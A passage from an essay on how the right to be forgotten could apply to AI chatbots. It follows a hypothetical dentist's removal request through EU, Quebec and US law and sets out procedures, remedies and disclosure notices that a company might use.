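If Dr M. complained about OpenAI to her own national authority, the Irish authority would normally lead the case. A single lead authority can build up expertise and treat companies consistently, but it is far from her town, her patients and the newspaper. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma mentioned an exception for cases that substantially affect people in only one member state. The exception didn't apply to OpenAI's whole service, but a local dentist's complaint might qualify, unless the lead authority chose to take the case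 itself.

### What courts do best

A court can compel a company to act, question witnesses and publish its reasons, but going to court is too slow and expensive for most requests. The Dutch surgeon asked Google to delist the "blacklist" in 2017 and lost her final appeal in 2022.

Courts don't automatically hear from absent readers either. Keller notes *La Vanguardia* had dropped out of *Google Spain* before the case reached the CJEU, because the Spanish authority had found its publication lawful. Free speech groups can ask to make submissions, as they did in *Hurbain*, but only once a case exists, and a reader who loses access usually has no claim to bring. Keller suggests an author might be able to challenge a regulator's order to delete their work, since the GDPR lets people challenge in court binding decisions that concern them. That wouldn't help if the company had deleted the work voluntarily.

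The cost looks more reasonable when one judgment guides thousands of later decisions. Keller (2026) says in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that the CJEU's later search cases have produced increasingly strong protections for expression, which partly answers her earlier worries. Courts should therefore have the last word on what the law means, even if they see very few requests.

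### Could a panel speak for the readers?

An independent panel could include an editor, a privacy lawyer and a person whose only job is to argue for absent users. It could decide faster than a court and would gain nothing by granting a doubtful request.

Google's Advisory Council had two weaknesses that a panel deciding these requests should avoid. Google chose its members, and the council gave general advice instead of deciding cases. A company can ignore advice more easily than a ruling, and a panel may hesitate to rule against the company that appoints its members. A regulator could appoint them instead and charge all AI companies a levy to fund the panel, much as the EU's out-of-court bodies need official certification while platforms pay their fees. The council's many dissents are less of a worry, because courts also split on these questions, as the judges in *Hurbain* did, and a panel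 can vote and publish its disagreements.

Data protection law may be a bigger obstacle. The CJEU's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 concerned a Romanian advertising site on which someone had posted a woman's photographs and phone number in an ad that appeared to offer sexual services. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but the court still held that it was a controller and that its GDPR duties took priority over the immunity hosts can normally claim. Keller thinks the ruling supports platforms' fear that they could breach the GDPR by showing certain disputed content to outside bodies. A panel on removal requests would need to see such content, so the law should expressly authorise its disclosure to the panel and bind the panel's members to secrecy.

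The panel could review a random sample of decisions rather than every one. Suppose a company grants 10,000 contested requests a year and 10% of those decisions are wrong. If the panel judged each case correctly, a sample of 200 would normally be enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. The panel could reverse the mistakes it found and tell the company which kinds recur.

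It seems best for the company to decide first, for the panel to hear appeals against refusals and check a sample of granted requests, and for courts to settle disputed points of law. Dr M. could then appeal a refusal to the panel, and the panel's checks on granted requests would give her patients some protection.

### How Quebec wrote the balance into law

All of these bodies need a rule to apply, and a legislature can write one. Elected lawmakers answer to patients as well as dentists, so readers get an indirect voice they lack in most individual cases.

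Under section 28.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act (Légis Québec, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*), the injury to a person's reputation or privacy must be serious and "clearly greater" than the public's interest in knowing the information or anyone's interest in expressing themselves freely. The person doesn't need to meet this test if spreading the information breaks the law or a court order.

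In Quebec, Dr M.'s injury must clearly outweigh her patients' interest, so she would lose if the two weighed the same. When she objects under the GDPR, the company must show grounds that override her interests, so she would win an evenly balanced case unless an exception such as freedom of expression applied. Two decision-makers could therefore agree on every fact about her and still reach opposite results, because the burden falls on her in Quebec and on the company under the GDPR.

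Section 28.1 also lists factors to consider, most of which are on the federal commissioner's list too. It adds the information's sensitivity, its context and any pardon, but doesn't mention whether the information concerns the person's work. The list is not exhaustive, so a reviewer can still consider Dr M.'s profession, but an inattentive one might overlook it.

The law also requires a company to reply within 30 days, and failing to reply counts as a refusal. If the company refuses, it must give reasons, cite the legal provision and explain how to challenge the decision. People can also demand that a search engine restore a link to information about them, which would help someone whose acquittal has become hard to find.

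Disagreements go to Quebec's information commission, which must let the parties present their observations if they can't settle. The law published on Légis Québec lets "any interested person" apply to the commission. Read broadly, this phrase might include a newspaper or even a patient, but the section that sets time limits deals only with people whose requests a company has refused. And since the company doesn't have to tell anyone else when it grants a request, a patient would rarely know there was anything to challenge.

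### Why Dr M. would probably lose in the United States

No legislature can set this balance for the whole world, and the United States sets it very differently. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, which a sheriff's department had released by mistake. The court held that a state may punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information only when the punishment is narrowly tailored to serve an interest of the highest order. Hiding a dentist's old suspension would hardly meet that standard. It is less certain how far this protection extends to sentences that a model composes.

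The First Amendment restricts governments, so an American AI company is free to grant Dr M.'s request, but she can't count on a court to order it.

Her position under state law is no better. *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* (Higa, Bedikian and Costa, 2025) says that the United States recognises no federal right to be forgotten and that state deletion rights generally don't extend to AI models. It describes a 2024 California law, AB 1008, as the first state attempt to apply such rights to AI systems that can output personal information. But California's privacy act excludes much publicly available information, including lawfully available government records and information from widely distributed media, and its right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person. That right probably doesn't cover the board's decision or the newspaper's report.

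### One set of weights, many countries

If a European authority orders a company to stop its chatbot from repeating the story, should a patient in Boston lose the answer too? Google's Advisory Council faced the same question and recommended delisting only on European versions of the search engine, though one member, Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, dissented. More than 95% of searches from Europe already used local versions. IAPP reports that the council also worried that a worldwide rule might set a precedent for repressive governments. In *Google v CNIL*, the CJEU later neither required nor prohibited worldwide delisting.

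Blocking by country can work even when everyone uses the same weights, because the company can apply the block after the model answers. The company could then show the detail to the patient in Boston and withhold it from one in Brussels. But the company has to know where the user is. People can disguise their location, and a business that builds the model into its own product may send every question from a single server, wherever its customers live.

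Unlearning can't be limited in this way. If the company changes the shared weights, the change affects users in every country, and so does any damage to related knowledge. The company could keep a separate version of the model for Europe, but it would have to maintain and test both versions. Even a European version would not fit the law throughout the EU, because member states have different rules on freedom of expression. Keller imagines Swedish and Estonian regulators disagreeing about the same kind of restaurant review.

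For contested requests, the fairest approach is to block the information based on the user's location. This lets Europe protect Dr M. within Europe without deciding what Americans may learn about her. Her protection is incomplete, since a prospective patient abroad can still read the story. But if the company erased true information worldwide at one country's request, it would find it harder to refuse a government that called reports about its ministers private. Changing the shared weights is easier to defend for information that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to want, such as a private person's home address.

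### When nobody can recall the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the final say, because it can't recall the copies. If it grants Dr M.'s request, it can add a filter to its own chatbot and remove the information from its next release, but a company that downloaded the earlier version can keep using it.

Each organisation that runs a copy then has to decide for itself. A hospital might withhold the suspension while a website that compares dentists repeats it, and either could be right, because their users need different things. Dr M. would have to find and write to each one. Some will be small firms without a privacy lawyer, which Keller expects to give in most readily. Others will ignore her. Anyone who runs the model for purely personal use falls outside the GDPR.

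Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires a controller that has made personal data public, and then has to erase them, to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants copies erased too. It is unclear how this applies to published weights, partly because of the dispute over whether weights contain personal data. The developer also may not know who has downloaded the weights. A notice that named Dr M. and described what to forget would spread the story to thousands of strangers.

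Independent copies help readers when one company wrongly removes a true story, because they may still be able to get it from another chatbot. But other copies may also reveal information that a company rightly removed, which is why open weights are worst for people with a strong claim. Their best protection comes before release, when the developer can still mask private information in the training data and test what the model reveals. Dr M. could hardly take part at that stage, because she would not yet know what the model will generate about her.

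## How could a deployed model handle a contested request?

When Dr M. writes to the company, its chatbot is already answering her patients' questions. The GDPR normally gives the company a month to decide what to change. No law sets out a full procedure for that decision, so the procedure below combines rules for search engines, general data protection law, OpenAI's current practice and several proposals.

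| Step | What the company does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Confirms that the requester is the person concerned or represents them | Law and current practice |
| Classify the claim | Gets the chatbot to repeat the claim, then decides whether it is invented, wrong in the source, out of date, or true and current | OpenAI already reproduces the claim; sorting it this way is a proposal |
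| Identify who else has a stake | Lists the readers, namesakes and other people in the story who would gain or lose | EU law requires the company to consider readers; the list is a proposal |
| Choose the narrowest adequate remedy | Starts with the mildest change and stops at the first one that deals with the harm | Law in Quebec, and in Strasbourg for news archives; a proposal elsewhere |
| Record reasons | Writes down why it chose this remedy and not a milder one | The GDPR requires reasons for a refusal; written reasons for every granted request are a proposal |
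| Allow appeal | Tells the requester how to complain, and has outsiders recheck a sample of granted requests | Law for the requester; a proposal for readers |
| Set a review date | Decides when to look at the request again | A proposal |

Much of the detail comes from *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014), which the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote for search engines. Under these guidelines, a search engine may ask for proof of identity, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate under national law, and it must protect the documents it collects.

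A chatbot company also has to check that the Dr M. in the answer is the Dr M. who made the request. Grasshoff and colleagues cite CNIL guidance that a company generally can't identify a particular person within a model, and warn that companies could use this as a loophole to refuse requests. But if the request concerns the chatbot's answers, the company doesn't have to find her in the model's weights. It can compare the answer with her registration number, her town and the address of her practice. It should then use those details as well as her name to limit the remedy, so that it doesn't affect a dentist with the same name elsewhere.

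The Working Party's rules also cover other spellings, family names and nicknames that the person can show are theirs. Each of these has its own namesakes, so the company should add only the variants that produce the story. To check for side effects, it can ask the chatbot a few questions about each namesake, the bookkeeper and the licensing board before the change, then ask them again afterward and compare the answers.

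The review date has the least support in existing rules. The closest is the EDPB's advice that regulators should consider how long the original publisher was supposed to keep the data, if such a period exists. If a sanction must legally come off the official register after five years, the company could schedule its review for that day.

A review could help or hurt Dr M.'s case, because she might retire or the board might suspend her again. The company would have to keep watching her to notice either event, which is a poor way to treat someone who asked for privacy. It would be better to set a review date and let anyone report a change sooner.

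### Five remedies, from mildest to strongest

The order below depends on how much readers lose. The last two columns show what a patient would learn from the chatbot.

| Remedy | "Who is Dr M.?" | "Was Dr M. ever suspended?" |
|---|---|---|
| Add context or the current legal status | She is a dentist; the board suspended her in 2012 for billing fraud and reinstated her in 2016 | Yes, in 2012; reinstated in 2016 |
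| Cite the source | The same, with a link to the board's decision or the newspaper's report | The same, with the link |
| Withhold the fact on open questions about the name | She is a dentist, with her address and opening hours | Yes, in 2012; reinstated in 2016, with the link |
| Withhold the fact everywhere | She is a dentist, with her address and opening hours | Nothing about her disciplinary record |
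| Block the name | Nothing | Nothing |

Adding context follows the same idea as the CJEU's rule in *GC and Others*, which requires search engines to put the latest outcome first. Context is especially valuable for doctors and dentists, whose duty of confidentiality often stops them from publicly answering a patient's accusations.

The Dutch surgeon who fought Google over a "blacklist" told the appeal court that Google's results had begun to include her entry in the official register, which she did not object to. She lost, but an AI company could still choose to cite the register instead of the blacklist when both support the same sentence.

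Withholding a fact everywhere is hard because a selective refusal can reveal it. If the chatbot confirms that other dentists have clean records but declines to discuss Dr M.'s, users will guess why. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 dentists in a region have won a removal. To hide which five, the chatbot would have to decline questions about the disciplinary records of the other 995 too. A general refusal like this does little harm when users ask whether a private person has ever faced criminal charges, but a lot when patients ask about members of a regulated profession.

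A name block is hardly ever the right answer to a contested request. It might be justified for a few days if the chatbot is generating false claims that someone committed a crime and the company has no narrower filter ready.

All five remedies can work by changing the chatbot's answers without changing its weights. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can play much of a role in fulfilling the right to erasure, except as an emergency measure when everything else would be disproportionate. That is a fair reading of the word "erasure", but in a contested case it helps that the company can switch a filter off. An appeal or review is of little use if the company can't restore the fact, and it can't easily put back what a model has unlearned.

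### Two questions about the same dentist

Delisting would treat "Who is Dr M.?" and "Was Dr M. ever suspended?" alike because both contain her name. Even a search for her name plus "suspended" would not return the delisted report. A chatbot can treat the two questions differently, so the third remedy in the table is milder than delisting.

The difference between the questions matters because the CJEU's main worry in *Google Spain* was the profile that anyone can get by typing a name. Someone who asks who Dr M. is may only want her address and would learn about the fraud by accident, while someone who asks whether the board ever suspended her already has the subject in mind and probably has a decision to make. Every short profile leaves out most of a person's life, so omitting an episode from 2012 need not mislead anyone. But answering "no" to the direct question would be a lie, and an evasive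 reply could mislead the user in much the same way.

Many questions fall between these two, and a workable test is whether leaving out the fact would mislead this particular user. The chatbot should mention the suspension if asked "Can I trust Dr M. with my bill?", because the fraud concerned bills, but it needn't if asked "Is she good with nervous children?" "Tell me everything about Dr M." is harder, since the user hasn't mentioned discipline but would expect to hear about it. The company could reasonably decide either way, as long as the chatbot never presents an edited answer as complete.

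Dr M. might object that the remedy fails because anyone can easily ask about the story directly. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 questions people ask about her would lead to the story, and 10 of those 50 ask about it directly. The remedy then keeps the story out of the other 40 answers. But if a consumer website advises patients to ask about every dentist's record, or if AI agents check it before each booking, thousands of people could get the story, and keeping it out of 40 answers will make little difference.

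This objection is decisive for people whose privacy should clearly prevail, and the company should withhold the fact about them everywhere. Dr M.'s case is different, because her patients have a good claim to a truthful answer and the newspaper's report is still online. The remedy gives her more modest protection by letting a neighbour or a parent from her child's school look her up without the chatbot bringing up what happened in 2012.

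Different agents should also get different treatment. An agent comparing dentists for a patient should get the full answer, because the patient has a decision to make. If a data broker's agent asks the chatbot the same direct question about everyone in town, it is building the kind of profiles that worried the CJEU. The company could treat such bulk queries as open questions, however the agent words them.

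### Four decisions

The table applies the procedure to Dr M. and three other hypothetical people. All four claims are true, and the company has verified each person's identity.

| Person | Answer to "Who is this?" | Answer to a question about the episode | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr M. | Leaves out the suspension | Gives the suspension, the reinstatement and the source | In two years |
| A candidate for the town council, convicted of tax fraud 18 years ago | Gives the conviction, its date and its current legal status | The same, with the source | A month after the election |
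| A private person acquitted of assault | Leaves out the case | Declines, as for any private person, but gives the acquittal to a user who already knows about the charge | Only if the case reopens |
| A woman who was the victim in a well-known trial 40 years ago | Leaves out the trial | Describes the trial without naming her | Only if she asks |

The Working Party's guidance weakens one of Dr M.'s better arguments, that she isn't a public figure. Under the guidance, members of regulated professions usually count as playing a role in public life, which is a broader category than public figures. The rule of thumb is whether finding the information under the person's name would protect the public against improper professional conduct. It also matters whether the person still does the same work, as Dr M. does.

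The passage of time helps her more. The Working Party gives the example of information from 15 years ago, which may be less relevant than information from last year, and her suspension is 14 years old. BDK Advokati's *Privacy overrides free expression in a Dutch blacklist case* describes a ruling against a website that listed nearly 900 health professionals, including dentists. Some of their disciplinary measures were no longer on the official register, and under the Dutch rule Dr M.'s wouldn't be either. However, a public blacklist is much more intrusive than a truthful reply to one patient, so the ruling supports leaving the suspension out of her profile more than hiding it completely.

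The company would put the 2012 suspension back into every answer about her professional background if there were a new finding of false billing or evidence that she had misled patients about the suspension. If she stopped treating patients, the company could treat her as a private person and withhold the suspension from all answers. If the board had suspended her for injuring patients, the suspension might still belong in her profile after 14 years.

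The candidate's conviction for tax fraud bears directly on whether voters should trust them with public money. The company would have to meet the "strictly necessary" test from *GC and Others*, but an election is one of the strongest reasons it could give. The candidate is still entitled to an answer that gives the date, the sentence and any pardon.

A court might give more weight to the sensitivity of the data. *Het 'right to be forgotten' en bijzondere persoonsgegevens* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses a Rotterdam ruling that Google could no longer link to a blog post about a lawyer's foreign criminal conviction in searches for the lawyer's name. The paper's full title includes the question of whether sensitive data leave any room for balancing. The "strictly necessary" test does leave some room, and it should, because otherwise a candidate could remove any conviction from a chatbot's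 answers, however relevant it was to the office.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who objects to a company's use of their data can demand that the company restrict that use while it considers the objection. The company can still use the data to protect another person's rights or for reasons of important public interest. It could rely on that exception to keep the conviction in the model's answers until it decides, and it should decide before the vote.

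The result would change if the candidate had been 16 at the time, or if the offence had been what the Working Party calls a "trivial or foolish misdemeanour" that nobody had debated. If the candidate loses and returns to private life, the conviction should probably be removed from open answers at the review.

Hardly anyone has a good reason to learn about the charge against the acquitted person, and disclosing it can do serious damage, as the Canadian case about a stayed charge showed. Mentioning the acquittal in every answer would be accurate, but it would reveal the accusation to people who had never heard of it.

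The exception is for users who already know about the arrest. If an employer pastes in an old report of it and asks what happened, a chatbot that said nothing would leave the employer believing the requester was guilty. The company should ask the requester whether they want the chatbot to mention the acquittal then, since most people probably would.

If prosecutors had appealed against the acquittal, the company might wait, as the Working Party allows regulators to do while a dispute over accuracy is ongoing. If the acquitted person had begun campaigning about the police investigation, the chatbot could discuss the case under their name. The company should look more closely if the court had stopped the trial only because of delay.

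Delisting would help the victim only partly, because a search for the trial would still return pages that name her. Under the approach in the table, the chatbot would also avoid linking her name to the trial, whether a user asks about her or about the trial. Readers would lose very little, since they could still learn about the crime, the evidence, the verdict and any change in the law that followed. To avoid confirming a user's guess, the chatbot should decline to identify any victim of such a crime, unless the victim has spoken publicly under their own name.

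If this woman had published a memoir about the trial, withholding her name would take away credit she had claimed. Another victim in the same trial might want to be remembered, so the company has to decide for each woman separately. The names of people killed by a government can be an essential part of the history, and their families may have fought to have them recorded. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although member states may make their own rules, so a request from a great-grandchild would have a weaker legal basis.

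### Telling users that something may be missing

If the chatbot leaves out Dr M.'s suspension without saying so, a patient may assume the profile is complete. If it adds "we have removed information about a disciplinary matter", the patient learns most of what Dr M. wanted to hide.

Search engines faced the same problem in 2014. The Working Party objected to notices that appear only when a search engine has removed a result, because they expose the person who requested the removal. It preferred a general statement permanently visible on the search engine's pages. Google chose something in between and displayed a notice on searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything. The LSE Media Policy Project's *Implementing the "right to be forgotten"* describes the regulators' approach as transparency "only in aggregate form".

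A little arithmetic shows what a notice gives away. Let $\pi$ be the share of names with a removal, all of which carry the notice, and let $d$ be the share of other names that carry it too. The chance that a name with a notice has a removal is

$$P(\text{removal} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + d(1-\pi)}.$$

If one name in 1,000 has a removal and no other name carries the notice, the chance that a name with the notice has a real removal is 100%. If a tenth of the other names carry it, the chance falls to about 1%, and if all of them do, it falls to 0.1%. The other names that carry the notice have to stay the same from day to day, or users could identify the real removals by asking repeatedly. No wording solves the problem, because patients and gossips read the same notice, and the more patients can learn from it about Dr M., the more everyone else can too.

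| What users see | What it tells a patient | What it reveals about Dr M. |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing, and the profile looks complete | Nothing |
| A general notice on all answers about people | The answer may be incomplete | Almost nothing |
| A reason code on the answers the company has changed | Something is missing, and on what legal ground | That she probably made a request |
| A public log without names | How often the company removes such facts, but nothing about this dentist | Nothing, if the categories are broad enough |

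Reason codes have a precedent on the web. Since 2016, web servers have been able to answer a request with HTTP status 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". The standard recommends that the response explain who made the legal demand, which law applies, and which people and material it covers. The code doesn't confirm that the page exists.

This works well when a government blocks a website, because the public should know who is responsible, but it works badly for personal histories. If a patient asks whether the board ever suspended Dr M. and gets a data protection code, the patient will take it as a yes. The company could still record a code internally for every removal, so that regulators and approved researchers can count the removals.

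A public log might list the type of person, the kind of claim, the remedy and the country for each decision. This would go further than the criteria and more detailed statistics that the Working Party encouraged search engines to publish. An entry such as "dentist, billing fraud, 2012" could identify Dr M. in a small country, so the company would have to merge rare categories. It should also make changes in batches and publish the entries later, because otherwise someone who saved the chatbot's earlier answers could match a new entry to a missing fact. Unlearning carries a related risk. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who could query a model before and after unlearning recovered some of the erased data.

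The company should write any notice itself, because a model may lack the information to explain why an answer is missing. The Independent reports that when ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, it listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible causes of the earlier failure, but these were guesses. Users also guessed, and one concluded that ChatGPT would be controlled to protect people with the means to arrange it.

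The best combination is probably a public log and a general notice on every answer about a person's background. For a dentist, the notice should also link to the official register, since few people look at such registers unprompted. The patient won't find a suspension that is no longer on the register, but that is because lawmakers decided how long it should stay visible.

### Should journalists and researchers see more?

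A company that only filters its model's answers could let some users bypass the filter. A historian of the well-known trial could then get the victim's name, and a reporter looking into dental fraud could get every known case. This wouldn't work if the company had masked the name in the training data or made the model unlearn the fact, because the model would no longer contain the information.

These users have better sources than the model, which weakens the case for giving them special access. The Working Party advised that delisting should not generally apply to the search tools on newspapers' own websites, so a reporter can usually search the local paper's archive for Dr M. A historian needs the court file or the original report rather than a chatbot's paraphrase. Under the third remedy, anyone who asks directly about Dr M.'s suspension gets the answer without needing special access.

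Researchers have a stronger claim when they study the removals themselves, because nobody can tell whether a company favours politicians over dentists without seeing what it removed and for whom. The Digital Services Act's conditions for approved researchers are a good starting point. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge.

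Those conditions would exclude many good journalists, such as a freelancer with no institution or a reporter at a commercial newspaper. Requiring a press card would be no better, because in some countries the state issues them, and many bloggers do serious reporting without one. The CJEU defines journalism broadly, regardless of who is doing it, which suggests assessing the project rather than the person. An applicant could explain the story, show why it needs withheld information, and name an editor or another person who will answer for how the applicant uses it. Access would cover only that story and end when the work is finished.

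Even then, a stalker could pose as a freelancer, and a background-checking firm could describe its business as research. The company would need to log each query and exclude the most dangerous information, such as the new name of someone in hiding. An independent panel or a regulator should decide which applicants get access, because the company could turn away reporters who had criticised it.

Two of the conditions that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada set for OpenAI's archive of old training data would also suit such a scheme. OpenAI may use the archive only for its stated purpose, and it must regularly check whether it still needs each dataset.

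Special access also leaves out the people with the most at stake. A professor could see a dentist's full record while a patient about to pay for treatment could not. A company should not use an access scheme to justify withholding more from everyone else. If a fact is important enough that outsiders should be able to check it, the company should first consider whether a milder remedy would let patients see it too.
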